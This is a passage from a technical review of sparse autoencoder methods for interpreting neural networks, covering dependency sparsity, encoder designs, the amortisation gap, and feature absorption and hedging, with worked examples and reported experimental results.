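| Orthogonal Jacobian penalty | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Recovery was much better for diverse structures than for fully dense ones, as the theory predicts. The penalty had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, its strongest setting raised scores by 0.11 to 0.15, from 0.68, 0.73 and 0.70 without it. The Hessian penalty, which acts on second derivatives and has no comparable guarantee, did almost as well. An MCC of about 0.8 falls short of the full recovery that the theorem guarantees with unlimited data.

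They then added the penalty to three existing methods for separating factors in images: FactorVAE, EncDiff (a diffusion model) and DisCo (based on a generative adversarial network). They used Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D, datasets with known factors such as colour, shape and viewpoint. For comparison, they also trained versions with latent sparsity, an L1 penalty on the latent variables themselves. The table shows the DCI score, one of their two measures, which is high if each learned variable is informative about only one factor. Each cell lists the scores for the original method, the version with latent sparsity and the version with dependency sparsity, in that order.

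| Method | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactorVAE | 0.484 / 0.477 / 0.575 | 0.135 / 0.113 / 0.144 | 0.345 / 0.325 / 0.384 |
| EncDiff | 0.901 / 0.891 / 0.947 | 0.250 / 0.241 / 0.256 | 0.676 / 0.684 / 0.667 |
| DisCo | 0.710 / 0.707 / 0.712 | 0.319 / 0.294 / 0.320 | 0.306 / 0.314 / 0.324 |

Across both measures, dependency sparsity scored higher than latent sparsity in 17 of 18 comparisons and higher than the original method in 16. The exceptions all involve EncDiff. On MPI3D, EncDiff had a lower DCI score with dependency sparsity than with latent sparsity or the original method. On Cars3D, it had a lower FactorVAE score with dependency sparsity than with the original method (0.756 compared with 0.779). The FactorVAE score measures how well the learned variables reveal which factor was held fixed across a set of images.

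Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and there were only three runs per setting. Locatello and colleagues, who found that the random seed had a large effect, used 50. The results are also weak evidence about sparse autoencoders for language models. Every object in these images has a colour and an orientation, so there is no obvious reason to expect most latent variables to be zero, whereas most features of a text are plausibly absent from any given token.

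### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The closest application to language models is in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Farnik, Lawson and colleagues wanted to understand what an MLP layer computes as well as what its activations represent. Even if standard SAEs on the layer's input and output both produce sparse codes, every output latent may depend on a large share of the active input latents.

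They therefore train the two SAEs together. The function connecting their codes decodes the input code into an activation vector, passes it through the MLP, and encodes the result with the second SAE. Both SAEs keep only the k largest latents. The loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors plus

(λ/k²) × Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j.

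With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But only k latents are active on each side, so at most k² entries matter, or 1,024 for k = 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for these entries that needs only three matrix multiplications and some fast elementwise steps. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one standard SAE.

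On Pythia-410M, a well-chosen λ made the Jacobian far sparser, with only slightly worse reconstructions and similar interpretability scores. Larger values of λ made reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

Farnik and colleagues ran two further tests of whether this sparsity comes from the network or only from the penalty. In the first, Jacobians were sparser for the trained transformer than for one with random weights, and adding the penalty made a larger relative difference for the trained one. This is better evidence of learned structure than interpretability scores, which earlier work had found to be about equal for trained and random transformers. Because a derivative describes only small changes, the second test used a larger one, subtracting 1 from active input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted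 the size of the change in the output latent, so most of the connections were close to linear. Connections were linear less often with standard SAEs, however, so the method itself creates some of this linearity.

Zheng and colleagues cite these results in support of dependency sparsity and add a test on GPT-2 Small, in which a Jacobian SAE had 62 dead latents out of 12,288, compared with 207 and 439 for two designs without the penalty. But their theorems concern the Jacobian of the map from latent variables to observed data, while Farnik and colleagues penalise the Jacobian between two sets of latents and leave both decoders linear. The Jacobian of a linear decoder with respect to the code is the dictionary D itself. Penalising it would favour atoms with few nonzero entries, and thus features stored in a few neurons each.

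### Superposition and exact zeros

Zheng and colleagues propose their theory as a rigorous tool for interpreting language models, including cases that sparse autoencoders cannot handle. Three of its assumptions conflict with the sparse linear model of superposition.

They assume that g is smooth with a smooth inverse on its image, so different values of Z always give different values of X. The smooth inverse requires the Jacobian's columns to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more columns than rows. There can therefore be no more latent variables than observed ones, which rules out superposition. Lachapelle and colleagues state this limit for their models, as do Nguyen and Fu for theirs.

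Zheng and colleagues call their assumption the nonlinear counterpart of the restricted isometry property. But that property only requires different *sparse* codes to give different vectors, which is possible even with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

Restricting Z to sparse codes would allow superposition, but the theorem also assumes that Z has a probability density that is positive everywhere. A variable with a density has no chance of being exactly zero, so this assumption rules out codes with exact zeros. Replacing the zeros with tiny random values would satisfy the assumption, but the codes would then fill all 4,096 dimensions, and g could no longer be one-to-one.

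The linear model also conflicts with sufficient nonlinearity. This condition requires that if an observed variable depends on five latent variables, its row of the Jacobian takes five linearly independent values at different data points. The Jacobian of a linear g is the same everywhere, so the condition fails whenever an observed variable depends on more than one latent variable. The theorems therefore do not include the uniqueness results for linear dictionaries as a special case, or vice versa.

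The theorems could still apply to activations that vary in fewer ways than the layer has dimensions, for example on a narrow set of inputs, if g is sufficiently nonlinear, but the dependency structure would still depend on the choice of coordinates. A pixel is a natural unit of an image, and a neuron may be a natural unit of an MLP layer, but the residual stream has no comparably natural axes. Rotating its coordinates preserves the information in the activation vectors, but a generic rotation makes every coordinate depend on every latent variable, which removes the diversity in the dependency structure that the theorems require.

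## What each sparse autoencoder design assumes

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary and codes even if its data don't follow the sparse linear model. When several dictionaries or codes fit the data about equally well, the autoencoder's design determines which ones it returns. The design is therefore an inductive bias, and choosing a design means guessing how the network's features are arranged.

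Most designs start with the same linear step, v = W(x − b) + c, which gives each latent a single number called its pre-activation. They differ in how they turn v into the code z, in their loss, or in the atoms they allow. In the table, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients.

| Design | Rule | Implied picture of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | zⱼ = max(vⱼ, 0); the loss includes λ‖z‖₁ | most coefficients are zero or small |
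| JumpReLU | zⱼ = vⱼ if vⱼ > θⱼ, otherwise 0; the loss includes λ‖z‖₀ | each feature is either clearly present or absent |
| TopK | keep the k largest entries of v, set the rest to 0 | every input contains the same number of features |
| BatchTopK | keep the nk largest pre-activations in a batch of n inputs | inputs contain k features on average |
| Matryoshka | add up the reconstruction errors of the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on | a few general features carry most of the content, and specific ones add detail |
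| Matching pursuit | select atoms one by one, each time from what is left of x | strong components can be removed before weak ones |
| Archetypal | every atom is a weighted average of activation vectors | features resemble actual data points |

### Penalties, counts and thresholds

The L1 penalty lowers the coefficient of a single active atom by λ/2 whatever its size, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 0.4 becomes zero. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive a closed-form solution for this kind of recovery problem and find that standard autoencoders shrink or lose features unless the true features are extremely sparse.

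The penalty also has a probabilistic interpretation, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) credits to Lubana and colleagues. If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise, minimising the loss for a fixed dictionary gives the most probable code under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖z‖₁). For non-negative codes, this prior makes the coefficients independent and exponentially distributed. Small values are then more likely than large ones, and the activity of one feature gives no information about the others.

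TopK has no sparsity penalty and therefore no shrinkage, and k sets the sparsity level directly. Its weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a dense technical phrase. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died during training if they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

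BatchTopK shares the budget of active latents across a batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, with pre-activations (9, 8, 7) and (3, 2, 1). TopK keeps two from each input, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first input and one from the second. This suits data in which some inputs contain more features than others, but it also gives more latents to inputs whose vectors are simply longer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs.

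JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 3, a pre-activation of 5 stays 5, whereas a ReLU with an offset of −3 would reduce it to 2. JumpReLU can therefore remove weak interference without shrinking strong activations. Its loss counts the active latents directly, and training uses a straight-through estimator, which supplies an artificial gradient near the threshold.

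### Order, residuals and data-like atoms

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and each has to reconstruct the input by itself. Suppose x = 10a₂ + a₃, where both atoms have length 1, and the smallest dictionary has a single latent. That dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 if the latent is a₂ with its coefficient of 10, and 100 if it is a₃ with its coefficient of 1. Training therefore puts strong or common components first. The design is meant to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the inputs of a general one.

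A matching-pursuit autoencoder replaces the encoder's linear step with a search. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, it repeatedly selects the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, but it does not recompute earlier coefficients. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected, so later steps tend to select new directions. This suits hierarchical features whose directions overlap within a level but little between levels.

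Archetypal autoencoders restrict the atoms instead of the codes. Each atom must be a weighted average of activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, although a relaxed version allows small deviations. This is meant to keep atoms close to the data and make them more similar across training runs. But the restriction can exclude features that never occur alone. In the earlier example of two atoms that were 53 degrees apart and always active together, the data directions ran from 17 to 36 degrees. An archetypal atom must lie in that range, which excludes both true atoms.

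### One vector, four supports

A sparse autoencoder's design can change which atoms appear to be present. Suppose the atoms are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and a₃ = (0, 1), and the network forms the activation vector x = 10a₂ + a₃ = (8, 7). If each latent's encoder direction equals its atom, the pre-activations without offsets are 8, 10.6 and 7.

| Design | Code | Support | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
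| ReLU, all offsets −5 | (3, 5.6, 2) | a₁, a₂, a₃ | (7.48, 5.36) |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 9 | (0, 10.6, 0) | a₂ | (8.48, 6.36) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (8, 10.6, 0) | a₁, a₂ | (16.48, 6.36) |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (0, 10.6, 0.64) | a₂, a₃ | (8.48, 7) |

TopK selects a₁ because a₁ overlaps strongly with a₂, so it counts the same part of x twice. Matching pursuit first subtracts a₂'s contribution from x. The residual then has an inner product of −0.48 with a₁ and 0.64 with a₃, so matching pursuit selects a₃ and finds the right support. Its coefficients are still slightly off because it does not go back to correct the first one.

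The example understates what the one-pass designs can do, because training can tilt their encoder directions away from the atoms. With encoder directions (1, −1.33), (1.25, 0) and (−0.75, 1), a plain ReLU gives the correct code, (0, 10, 1). But the same encoder gives 5a₁ the code (5, 6.25, 0), when only the first latent should be active.

### Encoders as projections

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences between encoders geometrically. A ReLU maps v to the nearest point without negative entries. TopK maps it to the nearest such point with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection that switches each latent on or off. These encoders find a permitted code that is close to v, whereas sparse coding looks for a code whose reconstruction is close to x. In the example above, (8, 10.6, 0) is the closest two-atom code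 to the pre-activations, but its reconstruction is far from x.

The projection determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK without offsets, it is a set of wedges that start at the origin, because doubling the input doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged. A latent can respond to one concept alone only if a region of the shape its encoder allows can separate that concept from the others. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality, because each encoder implies an arrangement of concepts that it can detect, and a known arrangement implies what kind of encoder would suit it.

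Suppose three concepts appear as clusters of activation vectors at distances 2, 4 and 6 from the origin along one direction. No flat boundary separates the middle cluster from the other two, and no wedge from the origin separates any of the three from the others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional clusters, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of a cluster's points and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents scored about the same on both clusters, and neither score was especially high.

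A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the data in each cluster varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of latents to the cluster and kept the error below 20% for nearly all clusters in most settings.

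Hindupur and colleagues then designed the SpaDE autoencoder for data with both properties. It gives each latent a prototype, a learned point in activation space, and replaces the linear step with the squared distances from the input to the prototypes. It multiplies these distances by a negative constant and projects the result onto the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. With prototypes at 2, 4 and 6 and a constant of −1, an input at 4 has squared distances of 4, 0 and 4 and gets the code (0, 1, 0). An input at 5 has squared distances of 9, 1 and 1 and gets the code (0, 0.5, 0.5). SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On activations of the vision model DINOv2, they scored 1 for four of ten image classes.

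The experiments show that the designs are not interchangeable, but "concept" here means a cluster that excludes all the others. In the sparse linear model, features are directions that can be added together. If the clusters at 2, 4 and 6 are one feature at three strengths, a single ReLU latent with activations of 2, 4 and 6 describes them correctly, and SpaDE splits the feature into three. The synthetic data also have the properties that Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE to handle. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting a design to the data, not as the best design in general.

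### Dependence between neighbouring inputs

All of these designs have losses that are sums over tokens or image patches, so the probabilistic interpretation treats their codes as independent. Rearranging the patches of an image, together with their codes, leaves the loss unchanged. Mencattini and colleagues report that Lubana and colleagues consider the independence assumption harmful for language because it ignores the order of the text.

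Mencattini and colleagues make the same case for images. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image did. Their Spatial-SAE writes each patch's code as the sum of two sparse parts. An extra penalty makes one part similar between neighbouring patches and favours contrast in the other, which is meant for edges and small objects.

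On synthetic data, this improved recovery of the known features in 288 of 300 settings, but the data came from the same two-part model. The results on DINOv2 are more informative. For all four autoencoder designs tested, the latents matched concepts better and covered more coherent regions. Reconstruction became worse, mainly for fine spatial detail.

Codes can be dependent even under an independent prior, because activation vectors already contain information about their context and the data can outweigh the prior. The ordinary loss simply does not favor a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

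### The amortisation gap

All the designs in the table except matching pursuit compute their codes in one pass with a fixed encoder. This is called amortised inference, because training the encoder once replaces a separate search for every input. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best code for each input.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a linear step followed by a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code exactly when the dictionary is overcomplete, so the amortisation gap cannot be zero. The gap appears even with three atoms of length 1 in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart, with non-negative coefficients and at most two atoms active. Every vector then has exactly one code, because it lies either along an atom or between two neighbouring ones.

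The first latent has to give the right coefficient for a₁ no matter how strongly a₂ or a₃ is active, so its encoder direction must be orthogonal to both. But the three atoms add up to zero, so the encoder direction is also orthogonal to a₁, and the latent cannot respond to its own atom.

The general proof uses the matrix WD, which contains each latent's response to each atom. By the same reasoning, WD would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But WD has rank at most d, which is less than m. The argument extends to the coefficients of TopK and JumpReLU if any two atoms can occur together. These designs may select the right support, but an active latent's coefficient is still a linear function of the input.

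The theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case. A one-pass encoder may still be nearly right on most inputs, and the limit does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps. O'Neill and colleagues explain that earlier recovery proofs for autoencoders do not contradict theirs, because those proofs assume random codes or weights that start near the true dictionary.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a wide hidden layer had an MCC about 0.1 higher than the standard one. When both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, sparse coding with a separate search for each input had an MCC more than 10% higher than the other methods. Results on GPT-2 were less clear. Latents from an autoencoder with a hidden layer in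 its encoder had a median interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and a method that searched for each code. They suspect that they had not trained the search method well.

A better encoder does not help if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data, then replaced their encoders with FISTA, an iterative solver for the L1 problem, which barely improved recovery. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of at least 0.95 even with 10,000 features, so the learned dictionaries were the main problem. Learning the dictionary with FISTA worked well for up to 500 features, but the MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000.

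This is compatible with Nelson and colleagues' results on synthetic data, where orthogonal matching pursuit chose much more consistent supports than the trained encoders did. That could only happen if the dictionaries were very similar, so the inconsistency there came mainly from the encoders.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a workshop paper, shows that the codes can be wrong even when both the reconstruction and the dictionary are perfect. It derives an upper bound on the error that depends on the dictionary's coherence and the sparsity level, and a lower bound from the instability of codes when they are decoded and encoded again. The TopK code (8, 10.6, 0) in the example above is unstable in this way, since it decodes to (16.48, 6.36), which encodes to (16.48, 17, 0). The paper proposes a penalty on this inconsistency, which improved recovery on synthetic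 data and representation quality on real data.

Other methods fall between one pass and a full search. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, group related latents to limit the computation needed to optimise codes for each input, and Nelson and colleagues use an encoder with several steps.

### BeFOND, a method without an encoder

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder. Its method, BeFOND, treats each atom as on or off and estimates the probabilities r that the atoms are on, which give the reconstruction Dr. BeFOND refines r repeatedly, using each atom's inner product with the residual x − Dr. When one atom accounts for part of the input, the evidence for overlapping atoms falls, an effect known as explaining away. In the example with four designs, a₁ has an inner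 product of 8 with the input but −0.48 with the residual after a₂.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a further limit on one-pass encoders, assuming that atoms switch on independently and that the noise is Gaussian. If an atom overlaps with another but isn't parallel to it, no function of a single fixed projection of the input gives the exact probability that the atom is on. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, where each latent's activation depends on all the pre-activations.

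BeFOND also changes the dictionary's update rule to compensate for differences in how often atoms are active. Under ordinary gradient descent, an atom active on one token in 10,000 gets updates that average a hundred times smaller than those of an atom active on one token in 100, for the same error. With BeFOND's rule, rare and common atoms in theory learn equally fast, provided that the codes stay fixed and the atoms are active, individually and together, at the rates assumed in the model.

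Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on Google's Gemma-2-2B language model, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 atoms and 50 million training tokens. At the largest size, classifiers that used a single BeFOND latent averaged 78.9% accuracy across 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same data, a Matryoshka design. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same data scored 0.748. JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on 8 billion tokens at this size, scored 77.4% on the classification tasks and 0.756 on RAVEL.

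BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope classification accuracy after about 6 million tokens. This comparison covers only the amount of data, and BeFOND's repeated steps use more computation per token. The methods differed less in accuracy when each classifier used five latents instead of one.

BeFOND assumes that each atom is either on or off, so its code has no separate place for a feature's strength. An atom that contributes half its length looks the same as one that is on with 50% probability. BeFOND's prior also treats atoms as independent, though Vafaii and colleagues plan to add interactions between pairs of atoms to the part of the model that estimates the codes.

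### A training method with a recovery guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, keep the one-pass encoder but change how it learns. In simulations, they found that a latent reliably learns a feature if the latent is active about as often as the feature occurs. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, controls this frequency through the offsets c:

1. Divide the latents into groups with target frequencies such as 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on.
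2. Scale the inputs to length 1 and train the weights to reduce reconstruction error, without a sparsity penalty and without changing the offsets.
3. At intervals, for example every 50 steps, measure how often each latent was active. If it exceeded its target, lower its offset in proportion to its largest recent pre-activation. If it was almost never active, raise its offset.
4. Keep all offsets between −1 and 0, and return to step 2.

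The recovery theorem covers a simpler version with a single group and one target frequency p. It assumes that n features have random Gaussian directions in d dimensions. In the main version of the theorem, each activation vector contains exactly s randomly chosen features of equal strength, and s stays constant as n grows. Each feature therefore occurs with frequency f = s/n. For large s, the target p must lie roughly between f and the smaller of √f and df. If the autoencoder is also wide enough and some technical conditions hold, then with high probability every feature has a latent whose direction comes close to the feature's own within a constant number of training steps.

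The required width is at least of order n × p⁻ˢ, which grows very quickly with s. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions with three active at a time, the largest allowed p is about 1/256, ignoring constants, so the theorem requires about 7 × 10¹⁰ latents. With 40 active features, it requires more than 10⁷⁷. In practice, far fewer can be enough. In a simulation with 128 features in 42 dimensions, the version with several groups recovered every feature using 8,192 latents.

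In that simulation, half of the vectors contained 3 features and the other half contained 20. TopK recovered 98% of the features with k = 20, but only 23% with k = 50. Group Bias Adaptation did not require the right k, but its target frequencies had to cover those of the features. With badly chosen targets, it recovered only 4% of the features.

Chen and colleagues describe their theorem as the first guarantee of this kind for training sparse autoencoders. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) had already proved convergence rates for gradient descent on autoencoders when the data have sparse codes, given a suitable starting point. The newer theorem covers training from random weights and allows more features than dimensions.

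Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 66,000 latents on the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen, their method balanced reconstruction and sparsity as well as TopK did and better than the L1 penalty did. They then compared six training runs with different random seeds. Only 0.37% of their method's latents, or about 240, had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% for TopK. By most of their criteria, the L1 penalty gave more consistent latents than either method. If every run had recovered all the features as closely as the theorem describes, each feature would have had a matching latent in every run. Either these activations contain only a few hundred such features, or they do not meet the theorem's conditions.

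## Features that training merges, splits or hides

Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem assumes that each activation vector contains a random selection of features, but real features depend on each other. Every labrador is a dog, for example, so a "labrador" feature should only be active when a "dog" feature is. With such dependence, the dictionary with the lowest loss can differ from the true one, even if the activations fit the sparse linear model exactly.

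### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Latents can fail to match features one to one in several ways:

- Feature splitting: a small dictionary has one latent for a feature, and a larger dictionary has several latents for its special cases. Each fires whenever its special case occurs, and together they cover the feature.
- Absorption: a latent seems to represent a general feature but does not fire on some of its special cases. A more specific latent fires instead, and its atom contains the general feature's direction.
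- Hedging: the dictionary has no latent for a feature, and the atoms for correlated features contain part of the missing feature's direction.

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023. One of their latents responded to base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters), and in a larger dictionary it split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. This need not be a problem, since the specific latents are still easy to identify. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent looks correct on most inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave it its name, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, compared it with hedging:

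| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation between the features | one occurs only with the other | any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents | each feature has one | only one feature has one |
| Cause | pressure for sparse codes | reconstruction error |
| Effect on a latent | its encoder direction and atom change differently | both change in the same way |
| In a wider dictionary | worse | better |

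### The arithmetic of absorption

Suppose the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are orthogonal unit vectors d and l. Labradors appear in 10% of inputs, which have the activation vector d + l. Other dogs appear in 20%, which have the vector d. The remaining 70% have the zero vector. The table compares two dictionaries with two latents each.

| | Atoms | Code for other dogs | Code for labradors | Active latents per input | L1 cost |
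| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | d, l | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Merged | d, (d + l)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the merged dictionary. In that dictionary, the "dog" latent does not fire on labradors. A plain ReLU encoder can compute the merged codes exactly. The encoder direction d − l gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors, and the direction √2 l gives 0 for other dogs and 1.41 for labradors.

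Training can also reach the merged dictionary gradually. Chanin and colleagues proved this by adding a share δ of the dog direction to the labrador atom and lowering the dog latent's activation on labradors to 1 − δ. If all atoms have length 1, the L1 cost is

0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which falls steadily from 0.40 at δ = 0 to 0.34 at δ = 1. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so training that starts at the correct dictionary moves away from it.

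Autoencoders without an L1 penalty have the same problem. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything with the merged dictionary, but with the separate dictionary it would have a squared error of 1 on every labrador. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder in a toy model with 12 features.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1, and it switched off completely when the general feature was weaker than usual. In a setup where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell only to 0.67.

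In terms of the uniqueness theorems, the supports are not diverse enough to isolate the labrador direction, which never occurs without the dog direction.

In the merged dictionary, a latent can also have the right atom but the wrong activations, or the reverse. The dog latent has the correct atom but misses a third of all dogs, while the labrador latent fires on exactly the right inputs but has an atom that is 45 degrees off. A 2026 workshop paper, *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, shows that in general, recovering the atoms does not imply recovering the activations, or vice versa. The two coincide only under particular conditions, for example when inputs with a single active feature dominate.

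### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the word's activation vector. For each letter, they found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

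No autoencoder's latents matched the probe's average F1 score. With few active latents per token, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. With many active latents, they had the opposite problem.

One latent at layer 3 fired on most tokens that start with S (F1 score 0.81), but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired there instead. Its atom's cosine similarity with the probe's "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the S latent normally does.

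Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model represents the initial S of "short" along the same direction as in other words, and that the autoencoder assigned it to a different latent.

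They also measured how often absorption happens. If a letter had several latents, such as one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l, they counted this as splitting and considered those latents together. They counted absorption if the probe classified a word correctly, none of the letter's latents fired, and one other latent similar to the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser autoencoders. They found it in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK designs trained on other models.

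The measure ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction, so it probably underestimates the rate of absorption. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. First letters are an extreme case, however, because a token always has the same first letter, which makes every latent for a particular word a special case of a letter feature. Absorption may be less common among features that depend less strictly on each other.

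### Too few latents

If the dictionary in the dog example has only one latent, the atom d leaves an average squared error of 0.10, all of it on labradors. Suppose the offset is zero and the encoder direction equals the atom. Tilting the atom 22.5 degrees towards the labrador direction then reduces the error to 0.059, and the latent now represents "dog, and somewhat labrador". The L1 penalty rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. Increasing λ does not solve the problem, because some tilt lowers the total loss for any λ small enough for the latent to fire at all.

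Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent on similar data, in which the special case made up 20% of the general feature's occurrences. The latent's cosine similarity with the special case was about a quarter of its similarity with the general feature. The calculation above gives a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies.

Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features are positively correlated but each can occur alone, the atom tilts towards the missing feature. A strong L1 penalty can prevent this, because the tilted latent fires on more inputs and so increases the penalty. If the features are negatively correlated, the atom tilts away from the missing feature, and the penalty does not prevent this. If they are independent, the latent is correct, but the decoder's offset includes the missing feature's direction, scaled to its average strength.

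To detect hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the original and the extended version. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, those parts should disappear in the extended version. They measured how much the difference between the two versions of the old atoms lay along the new atoms, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was much higher for autoencoders with up to 4,096 latents than for wider ones, but was still above zero at 65,536. When they added a single latent in one case, it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

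The measure may include effects other than hedging. For example, if atoms tile a curved feature, adding an atom would move its neighbours.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, while the small inner dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, with each level weighted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. This improved several benchmark scores compared with both equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder, but they do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

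### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents still mixes features if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and strength 1. Each occurs alone in 20% of inputs, and both occur together in another 20%. If only one latent can be active per input (k = 1) and there is no offset, atoms aligned with the two features give an average squared error of 0.20. If the first atom tilts 32 degrees towards the second feature and is also used for inputs that contain both features, the error falls to 0.076.

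Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic data with 50 orthogonal features, an average of 11 of them active. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, whereas the true dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. They also proved that if L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started training at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, and the atoms moved away from that solution.

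Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lowest error at a given sparsity. Below the true L0, this method would lead them to choose a wrong dictionary over the correct one.

An L0 of 18 also made some latents mix features, but many latents were still correct. Mistakes from a low L0 were harder to undo. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when training began with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many latents remained wrong when L0 began at 2 and rose to 11.

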